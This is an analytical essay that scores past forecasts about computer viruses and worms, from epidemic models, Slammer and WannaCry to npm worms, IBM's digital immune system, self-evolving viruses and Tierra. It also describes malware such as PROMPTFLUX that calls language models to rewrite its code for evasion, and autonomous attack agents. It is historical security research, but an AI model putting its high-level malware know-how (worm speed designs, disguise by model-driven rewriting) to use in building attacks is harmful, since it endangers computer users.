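In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani looked instead at networks in which some members have far more connections than others, as on the internet. In their analysis, a virus persists if the infection rate along a single connection, divided by the removal rate, is greater than ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where k is a machine's number of connections and the brackets denote an average over all machines. If every machine has four connections, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If 99% of machines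 have two connections and 1% have 200, the average is still about four, but the average square is about 404, and the threshold falls to about 0.01. A virus about 25 times less infectious can then survive, because it keeps returning to the well-connected machines and spreading again from there.

In the most uneven networks they studied, the average square of a machine's number of connections grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold falls towards zero. Even a virus that spreads weakly can then persist, but only on a very small share of machines, which is the pattern IBM had failed to explain. Real networks are finite, so some threshold always remains, and nobody has shown that office workers in 1991 passed disks around in this way. The result still changes the practical advice, because protecting the best-connected machines on such a network does far more to stop a virus than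 cleaning machines at random, which does little. Cohen had similarly found in 1984 that a few users accounted for most of the sharing on one computer system.

The equation also doesn't explain why β and δ take the values they do, and those reasons turned out to matter most. For example, Brain, one of the first PC viruses, nearly disappeared. Solomon thought this was because Brain was easy to detect, since it wrote its name on every disk it infected. White and colleagues thought it was because people no longer started their computers from floppy disks, which was how Brain spread. The model fits both explanations equally well, so it can't be used to decide between them.

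IBM's best forecasts came from studying the computers that viruses infected. In the early 1990s, file viruses, which attach themselves to programs, caused about half of all incidents. Boot viruses, which live in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, caused the other half. IBM's laboratory found that Windows 3.1 often would not start on a PC with a file virus, so the owner had to remove the virus, whereas most boot viruses went unnoticed. In 1994 the researchers predicted that boot viruses would keep spreading and file viruses would keep declining. By the second quarter of 1995, boot viruses caused nearly 90% of incidents. The prediction held for the reason they gave, although it covered only a year and continued a trend that had begun in 1992.

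In a 1995 paper, White and colleagues predicted that newer operating systems such as Windows 95 would make existing DOS viruses less common, and by 1997 boot viruses had declined steeply. They also expected the internet to revive file viruses as people began to exchange programs online. They were right that networks would help viruses spread, but people mostly exchanged documents rather than programs. Within months of the paper, a new kind of virus, the macro virus, was spreading through Microsoft Word files, and by 1997 the first of them, Concept, was the most common virus in the world.

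### Worms that spread in minutes

All these viruses needed a person to carry a disk or open a file. A worm released in November 1988 by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, needed neither. It used security holes to invade hundreds of computers on the early internet, perhaps thousands, in less than a day. Kephart pointed out that this was about a hundred times faster than the monthly updates that antivirus software then depended on. White and colleagues observed that such outbreaks ended within days, while disk viruses lingered for years, but added that worm outbreaks would not necessarily always be so brief.

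In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (August 2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted a mathematical model to the spread of Code Red, a worm that infected some 360,000 machines in July 2001. They then calculated what a better-designed worm could do. One design might take over the vulnerable part of the internet in about fifteen minutes, so they called it a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. They also argued that a slower, stealthier worm could take over more than 10 million machines.

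Slammer appeared five months later, shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured its growth from network traffic in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within 10 minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, the researchers' announcement, reported at least 75,000 infected machines.

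If Slammer had kept doubling at its initial rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two minutes and twenty seconds. It took longer because it ran short of new machines to infect and of network capacity to reach them. Removal had little effect, because a removal rate that would have ended any disk virus of 1991 makes no difference to a worm that finishes spreading in ten minutes.

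The forecast that a worm could saturate its targets in about a quarter of an hour was correct, though some readers doubted it when it appeared. The verdict is *held by a different route* because Slammer used none of the cleverer ways of choosing targets that Staniford and colleagues had expected to make a worm so fast. It was fast only because each copy could send out messages as quickly as its machine and connection allowed. Slammer also fell well short of taking over the internet, because it could infect only machines running particular Microsoft database software.

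An email worm called ILOVEYOU had already infected about 50 million machines in 2000, so their figure of 10 million was more modest than it sounds. The Conficker worm reached about 10 million after its release in 2008, though without the stealth they had described. They also proposed an even faster "flash" worm, which they thought could reach a million machines in under 30 seconds. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, revised this to 95% of a million machines in about half a second, based on simulations. No known worm has come close to these speeds, but the claim was about what such a worm could do and gave no date by which anyone would release one, so it is too vague to score as a forecast.

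### Why mass worms became rarer

Major worms became rarer after 2004, although extending the trend in 2003 would have predicted many more like Slammer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research centre GovAI, reviews a list of 17 major worms compiled by Tom Johansmeyer. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004, four from the next 13 years, and none from 2018 to 2023, when the list ends.

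| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | About 50 million | Individual |
| Code Red | 2001 | About 360,000 | Unknown |
| Slammer | 2003 | More than 75,000 | Individual, uncertain |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000 to 1 million | Individual |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1 million to 50 million | Criminal group |
| Conficker | 2008 | About 10 million | Criminal group |
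| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | North Korea |
| NotPetya | 2017 | About 670,000 | Russia |

The list includes only worms that some public source blamed for more than $800 million in damage, and these claims are poor evidence. Estimates for one worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing, and the figure on Johansmeyer's list is $65 billion. One source puts the damage from Melissa, an email worm of 1999, at over $1 billion, while the figure in its author's plea agreement is more than $80 million. Halstead and Righetti distrust the sums but conclude that the decline is real. They see no reason why the exaggeration should have changed over the years, and they have independent evidence that many of the worms infected large numbers of machines.

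They attribute it mainly to better defences. Most of the early worms travelled by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's new filter was blocking over 90% of unwanted mail. Microsoft also began issuing security patches on a regular schedule in 2003, expressly because of the worms. The following year it made automatic updating the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. In the epidemic model, filtering lowered β and patching took machines out of the susceptible population before a worm arrived, and neither required anyone to respond faster than Slammer could spread.

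Writing a successful worm also became too much work for hobbyists to do in their spare time. One study that Halstead and Righetti cite estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks to write, and that the average effort to write a piece of malicious software rose from one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. WannaCry and NotPetya each probably took at least a year of work by people with the skills of a state agency.

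The people who still had the skill often had reasons not to use it this way. A worm that spreads worldwide attracts police from many countries. The Ukrainian criminals behind Conficker built a network of about 10 million machines, then hardly used it because it had drawn too much attention. Extorting money from a few rich victims also takes less negotiation than extorting it from hundreds of thousands of poor ones. For the hobbyists, who mostly weren't after money, improved defences are the better explanation.

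### WannaCry and NotPetya

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. Two worms used them within about two months. WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, looked like ransomware but gave its victims no way to recover their data.

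WannaCry and NotPetya infected far fewer machines than the largest worms of the early 2000s, such as ILOVEYOU. WannaCry infected about 230,000. The figure for NotPetya is about 670,000, but it rests largely on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. Yet Halstead and Righetti think these may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. They estimate that WannaCry caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage, and that NotPetya caused around $10 billion, or some $15,000 per machine it infected. The best study of NotPetya found direct losses of $1.8 billion at eight large firms outside Ukraine, and a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue among companies that depended on them. Some of that revenue probably went to competitors, so the loss to society may have been smaller. However, the study left out Ukrainian companies.

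Both attacks could have been much worse. Patches against both worms had been available for one or two months, so many potential victims were already safe. WannaCry also had an off switch, apparently included by mistake. The worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped encrypting if the address responded. A security researcher registered the address seven hours into the attack. WannaCry's bitcoin accounts took in only about $250,000.

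The two worms showed that mass outbreaks had become difficult to cause, but that anyone who obtained the right tool could still cause one. According to press reports, NSA analysts spent nearly a year developing the main tool, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost $100,000 to $1 million. Forecasts based on the equation could not have anticipated the leak of such a tool. They also predicted the number of infected machines, which by 2017 had become a poor measure of harm.

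### Worms in package registries

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages from public registries, and many packages depend on others. In September 2025 a program called Shai-Hulud began copying itself through npm, the main registry for the JavaScript language, using the accounts of developers whose machines it had infected. It is usually called a worm, though it inserted itself into other people's packages, as a virus does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second version in November left stolen data in over 25,000 public code repositories, and more worms of this kind followed in 2026.

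Staniford and colleagues did not model this sort of spread, in which a program travels through software that people install on purpose. Patches don't help much, because automatic updating, which did much to end the mass worms of the early 2000s, can itself deliver an infected package. Registries are also extremely uneven networks, in which most packages have few users and a handful have millions. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that even weak infections could persist in such networks. But a registry's owner can delete an infected package for everybody at once, which nobody could do with floppy disks. Defenders therefore have a very high removal rate once they know what to delete.

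### The digital immune system

In 1994 Kephart, at IBM, concluded from the company's work on spread that existing antivirus methods were "doomed", and he expected them to fail within a few years. A human expert needed hours or days to analyse a new virus, choose a short byte sequence that scanners could use to recognise it, and write a repair procedure. Two or three new viruses were already appearing each day, and he expected that networks would soon carry them around the world before any customer had installed an update. The following year White and colleagues, also at IBM, wrote that defences would have to respond "probably more quickly than humans can respond".

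Their answer was a digital immune system, and by 1997 they had a prototype. It worked as follows:

1. A program on each PC watched for suspicious changes and sent a copy of anything that looked like a virus to a central computer.
2. There, a test machine ran the sample alongside decoy programs, so that the virus would infect them.
3. Other software compared the infected decoys and picked out a sequence of bytes that was very unlikely to occur in legitimate programs. It also worked out how to repair infected files.
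4. The central computer sent the result back to the infected PC, and the system passed it on to neighbouring machines.

The analysis usually took less than five minutes. *The Internet Strikes Back* reports that some competitors thought the idea was overblown. In it, White said that only an immune system would allow cyberspace to exist.

The forecast that viruses and worms would spread faster than people could respond *held*. Paxson, Savage and colleagues wrote that Slammer had spread too quickly for people to do anything about it. IBM's system would not have stopped Slammer either. It took nearly five minutes to prepare a cure, which would have reached most victims too late because the worm's scanning peaked about three minutes after its release.

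The forecast that defence would have to become automatic was correct, though mainly through methods other than those predicted. Antivirus companies automated most of their routine analysis, much as Kephart had proposed. But mail filtering and automatic patching, which prevent infections instead of curing them, did the most to end the run of mass worms. The computer security researcher Somayaji (2007) judged that biological metaphors had been more successful at describing malicious software than at helping to build better defences.

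The prediction was wrong if it meant that machines would replace human analysts. Analysts stopped reading every new virus and focused on the unusual ones, and a person stopped WannaCry by examining its code and registering a web address for a small fee.

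## Whether computer viruses would evolve without their authors

People wrote the viruses and worms that spread around the world, and wrote new ones when defenders learned to stop the old ones. Several forecasters expected viruses to begin adapting without anyone planning it, because if a virus could vary by itself, the copies that scanners missed would leave more descendants.

### What the forecasters expected

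Farmer and Belin wrote that the viruses of 1990 evolved "primarily through the intermediary of human programmers", and that random changes almost always destroyed them. But they expected viruses to become more complex as computers became more common and better connected. They thought someone was likely to eventually create a virus with "a robust capacity to evolve", which would progress far beyond its initial form. They gave no date for this virus, so we have to use the range for their whole forecast, 2040 to 2090.

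Mark Ludwig, who published books of working virus code, tried to make viruses evolve on their own. His *Computer Viruses, Artificial Life and Evolution* (1993) included the Darwinian Genetic Mutation Engine, a program that other programmers could add to a virus. Dibbell wrote in a 1995 Wired article, quoted in Elon University's database of old predictions, that viruses with the engine easily evaded existing scanners. He thought the engine might turn the "hacker-driven pseudo-evolution" of viruses into something very like real evolution. But Ludwig himself concluded from his experiments that Darwinian mechanisms alone were not fertile enough to have produced life as we know it.

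Ludwig called the evolution he saw "reactive" rather than creative. The reviewer Gert Korthof replied in *Reactive or creative evolution?* that this is no objection to natural selection, since predators and prey also evolve by reacting to each other. Korthof is right about the biology, but Ludwig's distinction is still useful for software, because a virus can get better at hiding from scanners without gaining any other ability.

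According to Elon University's record of the same Wired article, Langton went further, predicting that the world's computer networks were fast becoming complex enough to support "a staggering diversity of autonomously evolving programs".

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, was much more sceptical. He thought a programmer could conceivably make a virus that evolved, but that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. A typical virus of the time was 200 to 4,000 bytes. He doubted that a virus so large could run on enough machines to evolve.

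The last of these forecasts, *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2008), came from two researchers in digital evolution and an antivirus specialist at Symantec. They agreed that no self-evolving virus had yet appeared, apart from some failed attempts. But they argued that if someone found a good enough source of variation, complex new behaviour would become "an expected result rather than an improbability", and antivirus programs that look for suspicious behaviour would quickly stop working.

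### Why random changes break programs

For Farmer and Belin, and later for Iliopoulos and colleagues, the difficulty was variation. Ordinary program code is brittle, meaning that it tends to stop working after a small random change. Take a made-up program that fills cells 1 to 50 of a computer's memory and copies itself with these three instructions, where *n* starts at 1:

1. Copy the contents of cell *n* to cell *n* + 100.
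2. Add 1 to *n*.
3. If *n* is 50 or less, go back to instruction 1.

The program puts a full copy of itself in cells 101 to 150. The table shows what happens if a single number changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| "+ 100" becomes "+ 10" | The program overwrites itself |
| "Add 1" becomes "Add 0" | It copies the first cell forever |
| "50 or less" becomes "40 or less" | The copy lacks its last ten cells |
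| "instruction 1" becomes "instruction 2" | It copies one cell and then only counts |
| "50 or less" becomes "59 or less" | The copy works, with nine unneeded cells after it |
| "+ 100" becomes "+ 200" | The copy works, in a different place |

Four of the six changes are fatal, two are harmless, and none gives the program a new ability. Real code can tolerate a much smaller share of changes than this example. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the share for x86 code, the machine language of most PCs, at a fraction of a percent. They wrote that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of changes are neutral, neither helping nor harming.

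Neutral changes matter because a new ability often needs several changes that are useless one at a time, and the program has to keep working through all of them. Suppose every copy of a virus carries one random change. If 25% of changes are harmless, a program has to make four copies, on average, to get one that works. If only 0.5% are harmless, it has to make 200, and defenders will remove some of those. A virus that changes less often makes fewer broken copies, but it also produces fewer new versions. An ordinary virus left alone hardly changes, because computers copy data almost perfectly.

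Iliopoulos and colleagues did not think lack of time prevented computer viruses from evolving. In one long experiment, *E. coli* bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. A virus that reproduced once a minute would reach that number in 22 days. They accepted that mutating machine code would never work, and proposed that an evolving virus should instead pick up whole pieces of working code from its surroundings. Adding a complete function is much less likely to break a program than changing an instruction at random. This is a reasonable answer to the brittleness of machine code, but they supported it with theory and past accidents rather than by building such a virus.

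Another way around the problem is to use a machine language that tolerates more changes, as the builders of digital organisms do. In 2010 Sperl built what he believed was the first such system to run on an ordinary operating system, Windows XP. *Imitation of Life* (Sperl, 2011) reported that the system's programs withstood mutation better than usual x86 code. But *Taking the redpill* (Sperl, 2011) acknowledged that natural selection had been nearly absent from the experiment, so whether selection would turn these programs into anything new remained untested.

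### Four things people call evolution

Writers on computer viruses have used the word "evolution" for at least four different things:

- *Editing by authors*: a person alters an earlier virus and releases the result.
- *Disguise*: a program's code looks different from copy to copy but does the same thing.
- *Selection by defenders*: scanners and patches remove some variants, and the ones they miss leave more copies.
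- *New function*: a change that no person chose gives a program an ability its ancestors lacked, and its copies inherit the ability.

For Farmer and Belin's forecast to come true, viruses must develop new functions. Selection by defenders would help, but it only sorts variants that already exist, and it can sort variants written by people just as well as random ones.

### Family trees

Farmer and Belin observed that computer viruses fall naturally into a family tree with well-defined lineages. The tree shows that later viruses descend from earlier ones, but it is not evidence that they evolve. Successive editions of a textbook would also form a tree, even though textbooks do not mutate.

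People made the changes to computer viruses. Spafford knew of more than a dozen variants of some IBM PC viruses. Some differed by two or three instructions, while others had different messages, triggers or ways of replicating. Programmers had made them to get past antivirus software or to do different damage. Programmers also wrote behaviour that looked natural. The DenZuk virus, for example, sought out copies of the Brain virus and overwrote them. By 2007 attackers were creating over 700,000 malicious programs a year, and as far as Iliopoulos and colleagues knew, people had engineered all of them.

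*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (2014) compared 25 years of malicious software to the way plants colonise bare ground, where weeds give way to shrubs and then to trees. The comparison fits what happened when boot viruses declined and macro viruses took their place. But ecological succession is about which species replace which, and people could produce the same sequence by writing each new kind of virus themselves. Both the family trees and the succession show that authors edited the programs, while defenders and changing technology affected which ones survived.

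### Viruses that change their appearance

By the early 1990s, some viruses varied without their authors' help. A polymorphic virus encrypts or rearranges its code differently in each copy, so scanners cannot find it by searching for a fixed sequence of bytes. Some authors released polymorphic toolkits that other people could add to their own viruses. Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole body using different instructions that have the same effect. For example, they can replace "add 2" with two "add 1" instructions.

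These changes only disguise the virus. Spafford pointed out that polymorphic viruses changed at random in structure but not in function, and that a person had designed the pattern of changes. Iliopoulos and colleagues later said the same of the most sophisticated metamorphic viruses, and called such changes "cryptic variation". Defenders who learn to recognise what a virus does can stop every disguised version at once.

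Disguise of this kind also tends not to be inherited. If each copy's appearance is random, the offspring of a copy that escaped a scanner are no more likely to escape than any other copy's, so selection can't improve the disguise over generations. Ludwig's engine seems to have been an exception. Dibbell described scanners shaping its later generations, which requires a surviving copy to pass on some of what helped it survive. That would be natural selection in software, though it affected only how the virus looked.

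### Mutants that survived by accident

A few viruses did survive chance mutations. Iliopoulos and colleagues described a copy of the CIH virus that suffered random damage to an inessential part of its code. It could still replicate, but most scanners no longer recognised it. An error in Microsoft Word produced thousands of variants of macro viruses. Many kept working because their writers had included code to skip over errors, so only a single copying command had to stay intact. Macro viruses tolerated errors better than machine code did, and they produced more working mutants, as the theory predicts.

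These cases weaken the claim in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that variants differ in reproductive success only if they differ in function. The damaged CIH virus functioned exactly as before, but it had an advantage over its relatives wherever scanners looked for the original. It meets all three of Lewontin's conditions (variation, heredity and selection), although the damage only helped it avoid detection.

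Combinations of programs came closer to producing new functions. A virus called Pinfi infected worms and travelled with them into environments where it had not replicated before. Nobody seems to have planned this combination, and it helped both programs survive, but people had written both of them. Macro viruses that infected the same document sometimes merged. Spafford mentioned two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined to form infections unlike either parent, but most of the offspring could not reproduce. Evolution in Farmer and Belin's sense would need a long series of lucky accidents, and Iliopoulos and colleagues described no case in which one such accident built on another.

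### Malware that calls a language model

Since 2025 some malicious programs have had a new source of variation, large language models. These are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including program code, and they can rewrite a program while keeping it working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware the group had found that used such models while running.

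The most relevant case is PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in June 2025. It was designed to have Gemini, Google's model, rewrite its code to evade antivirus software. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour, and each rewrite had to preserve the instructions for making the next. PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. In principle, it therefore had replication, heredity and a source of variation that does not break the code.

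In practice the program did very little. Its author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code with the new, and Google found that the program, as it stood, could not compromise a victim's machine. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind it. Even if the program had worked, the changes would only have disguised it, because its author asked for code that looked different but did the same job.

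Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) added more cases and called the use of models for disguise "often experimental". The table covers the main programs in both reports.

| Program | What the model did | Did the program copy itself? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrote the program's code | It tried to | Disguise, unfinished |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands for collecting documents | Not reported | New commands that no copy inherits |
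| PROMPTLOCK | Wrote parts of a ransomware attack as it ran | Not reported | New code that no copy inherits |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless decoy code | Not reported | Editing by authors, for disguise |
| PROMPTSPY | Chose taps and swipes on an infected phone | Not reported | New actions that no copy inherits |

Some of these were used in real attacks. A Russian state group used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM were used against Ukrainian organisations. The model did not always contribute much. LONGSTREAM's code checked in 32 separate places whether the computer was on daylight saving time, apparently to make the program look harmless.

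*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) found that a commercial model could cheaply produce large numbers of versions of attack code that differed in structure but behaved identically. This solves the problem of brittleness when the goal is only to change the code's appearance. The study provides little evidence about whether models can create new functions, because it counted only versions that behaved alike.

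By November 2026 the newest systems did more than disguise code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) reported that attackers were increasingly using groups of autonomous AI agents. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, described one system from the report, exploit_agent. It could identify the flaws a software update had fixed, write an attack on machines without the update and attempt it, without a hacker directing each step. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said attackers were mostly still going after known flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale".

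A system like exploit_agent creates new functions that no person specified in detail. But a person chose its purpose, and it ran on its operator's server and produced attacks. Nothing in Google's account suggests that it reproduced or passed anything on to descendants.

### Scoring the forecast

The case that the prediction *held by a different route* begins with brittleness, which Farmer and Belin saw as a major obstacle, as did Iliopoulos and colleagues. Language models have largely removed it, since they can change a program without breaking it and can also write functions it never had. PROMPTFLUX combined copying with rewriting, though badly, and exploit_agent responded to new software updates faster than a person could. On this view, software now adapts to defenders without an author making each change, and the forecasters were wrong only in expecting the changes to come from mutation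 and selection.

This route would have surprised Ludwig more than it would have surprised Farmer and Belin, who had written that artificial life would ultimately need "computer programs capable of writing other computer programs" and expected deliberate redesign to play a large part in its evolution. The weakness in the case is that it combines abilities shown by separate programs. No single documented program has copied itself in the wild, gained a function that nobody chose, and passed that function on to its copies.

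The prediction can be judged to have *failed so far* because the conditions Farmer and Belin named arrived long ago. Computers became vastly more common, complex and connected. Attackers released hundreds of thousands of new programs a year, and scanners constantly checked for them, which ought to have favoured any virus that could adapt by itself. Spafford found no such virus in 1994, nor did Iliopoulos and colleagues in 2008, and Google's reports up to November 2026 describe none. Attackers may have had little use for one, since they can edit a virus to get the change they want, while an evolving virus might become harmless, as Iliopoulos and colleagues admitted.

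"Failed so far" is the better of the two descriptions of the record up to December 2026, but Farmer and Belin's forecast is formally *not yet due* because its range does not begin until 2040. Langton's prediction is *too vague to score*. He said that networks were becoming rich enough to support evolving programs, but he did not predict that they would appear by any particular time. The prediction about behaviour-based detection remains untested because it depended on someone first making an evolving virus.

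Spafford was right about the viruses of his day, and partly right about size. The model that PROMPTSTEAL used has 32 billion parameters, or about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, thousands of times the size of the PC operating systems of 1994. But Spafford assumed that a virus would have to carry everything it needed to evolve. PROMPTFLUX was a short script that used a model over the internet, so the model's size did not limit where the script could run. Relying on a remote model did give defenders another way to stop it, because the company that runs the model can cut off access. A virus that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could not be stopped this way, but it would need a machine powerful enough to run the model.

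## Tierra and the forecast of ever more complex digital organisms

In January 1990, programs on a laptop in Delaware began within minutes to gain one new ability after another by chance, which no known computer virus has done. They ran inside Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), a simulated computer that the tropical biologist Thomas Ray had designed so that programs could survive random changes. Ray hoped that evolution would eventually produce software more complex than anything people could write, and he spent about ten years trying to make this happen.

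### How Tierra works

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes a block of memory, the "soup", with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program in the soup has its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns. A run begins with a single program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. Ray wrote it only to test the simulator, and it does nothing except reproduce:

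1. It searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and its end, and works out its length from their positions.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It gives the copy a processor of its own, then goes back to step 2 to make another.

The soup fills up after about 400,000 instructions, when it holds roughly 375 programs. A routine called the reaper then starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up as others die, and a program that makes an error moves up one place. The oldest programs and those that make the most errors therefore tend to die first.

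Tierra also changes the programs at random. It flips one bit somewhere in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed, and makes an error about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Occasionally an instruction gives a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

Ordinary machine code is brittle partly because its instructions contain numbers, and most wrong numbers send a program to the wrong place. Tierra has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. To jump to another part of its code, a program gives a short pattern, such as 0001, and the processor goes to the nearest copy of the opposite pattern, 1110. The jump still works if the code in between grows or shrinks. Ray borrowed the idea from biology, where molecules with matching shapes bind to each other. Ray and Hart (1999) add in *Tierra Tutorial* that no error can crash the simulated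 computer, because an instruction that fails has no effect.

These features reduce brittleness but don't remove it. Four out of five changes to a pattern still destroy it. The choice of instructions also matters. When Ray later compared four instruction sets, two produced a lot of evolution and two produced little.

Tierra has no fitness function, but Ray had some influence over selection because he could set the length of the turns to favour short programs, long programs or neither.

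### Parasites, resistance and shorter programs

Before writing Tierra, Ray visited Langton and Farmer at Los Alamos. Levy's *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (1992) reports that they warned him programs were too brittle for his plan to work. Ray believed them and expected to need years. But after first running the system on the night of January 3, 1990, he found that he "never had to write another creature". Langton and Farmer's forecast failed because Ray's instructions tolerated mutation much better than they had expected.

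Parasites appeared early in nearly every run, and changing a single bit is enough to produce one. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program treats the start of the copying routine as the end of the whole program and copies only the 45 instructions before that point. The short copy lacks the copying routine, but programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though not overwrite it. The short program therefore finds the routine in a neighbour and uses it.

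Other kinds of program followed, and Ray recorded their lengths:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Used a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, while the 45-instruction parasite died out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Survived alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself, and made parasites copy it too |
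| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between two social programs and took over their processors |

In Levy's account, some hosts became resistant by no longer leaving a record of their size and location, which the parasites had relied on. Later parasites got around this by measuring themselves.

Parasites multiply faster than their hosts because they have less to copy. When hosts become scarce, most parasites can't find a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper removes them and the hosts recover. Ray also found that parasites preserved variety. He put 20 sizes of self-copying program into a soup with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes remained. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

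The programs also became more efficient, by a factor of up to 5.75 according to Levy. One 72-instruction program evolved a version of "unrolling the loop", a trick human programmers use to do more work on each pass through a loop and spend less time counting passes.

Parasitism and resistance were new, heritable functions that no person chose. They are strong evidence that natural selection can work on programs whose code tolerates mutation, but weak evidence for growing complexity. Most of the new programs were shorter than the ancestor, and the parasites, social programs and cheaters could not reproduce alone.

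Some programs did grow longer. When Ray gave long programs extra processor time, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. When the division of processor time favoured neither long nor short programs, lengths stayed near 80 instructions while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then suddenly rose to between 400 and 800. Two populations died out soon after their programs reached 700 to 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that they had become too long to copy accurately, and his usual error rates support this. At those rates, an 80-instruction program has a copying error in one of every 12 to 31 copies, while a 1,000-instruction program averages 0.4 to 1 error per copy.

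Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended in 1991, but in 2000 he wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The claim that Tierra was open-ended therefore failed. The community of programs had arguably become more complex before it settled down, but the individual programs generally had not. The failure also mattered for Ray's larger ambition, because he had defined life as self-replication together with open-ended evolution, and Tierra had only self-replication. Other researchers later built worlds that they hoped would not settle down.

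### A nature reserve on the internet

Ray offered an explanation for the lack of complexity well before 2000. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wrote that on a single computer there was "just no need to do anything more complicated than copy yourself quickly", because a simple program of 20 to 60 bytes will always beat a more complex one, which takes longer to copy.

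Ray proposed running Tierra on thousands of internet-connected computers, using processor time their owners did not need. An article from the California Academy of Sciences reported his estimate that a single machine able to provide enough complexity would cost $300 million. Ray wanted to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals a little over 500 million years ago. Before then, life had consisted mostly of single cells for about three billion years.

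Ray gave several reasons to expect this.

- **Speed.** Computers work at electronic speed, so digital generations are very short. Ray also called carbon chemistry "a lousy medium for information processing". If evolution could make a human mind out of carbon, he argued, it should do better in a medium designed for computing.
- **A varied environment.** Tierra's programs live on processor time, and the amount available on each computer would depend on what its owner was doing. More would be free at night, so programs might gain by moving around the planet to stay on the dark side. To do this well they would need to sense conditions on other machines, predict changes and avoid all crowding onto the best machine.
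- **Other organisms.** Some tropical rain forests grow on plain white sand. Their hundreds of thousands of species are adapted mainly to each other, so the surroundings do not have to be as complex as the life in them. Tierra's parasites and hosts had already adapted to each other in this way.

The argument about speed is the weakest. Fast generations help only if evolution continues, and Tierra had shown that it could stop. The other two reasons have more support, but they don't show that an explosion would follow. Ray acknowledged that using evolution to generate complexity would probably be hopeless if complexity had risen steadily through the history of life. His plan depended on explosions like the Cambrian one being a general property of evolving systems, and biologists know of only one. In 1991 he had warned that biology has "a sample size of one", so nobody can tell which features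 of life are peculiar to Earth.

Ray wanted evolution to run freely. People know how to breed better corn from poor corn, he wrote, but not how to breed corn from algae, and someone who had seen only algae could not even imagine corn. Programmers who breed software towards a chosen goal have the same limitation. In Ray's plan, "digital naturalists" would watch for anything useful, capture promising programs, breed them, sometimes add handwritten code, and finally remove the programs' ability to reproduce so that companies could sell them.

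Ray thought these programs would not suit accounting, which requires exact answers, but might suit fuzzier problems such as recognising patterns. Users could judge a program by its behaviour without understanding how it worked, just as an owner can see whether a guard dog barks at strangers without checking the wiring of its brain. The most obvious products would be agents that find their way around networks. He thought the reserve was much less likely to produce software for controlling robots or recognising speech and images, because its programs would not normally encounter that kind of information.

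Ray also wrote in the proposal that digital evolution might be "too slow to be a practical tool for software generation", and that it was an open question whether evolution could reach such complexity in computers at all. Nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve, though he thought a few years would probably be enough to get a sense of the possibilities.

### What Network Tierra produced

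In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) still planned to recruit thousands of people. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) reports that the tests he ran used about 150 machines at seven sites in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra ran in the background and stopped for ten minutes whenever someone touched the keyboard or mouse.

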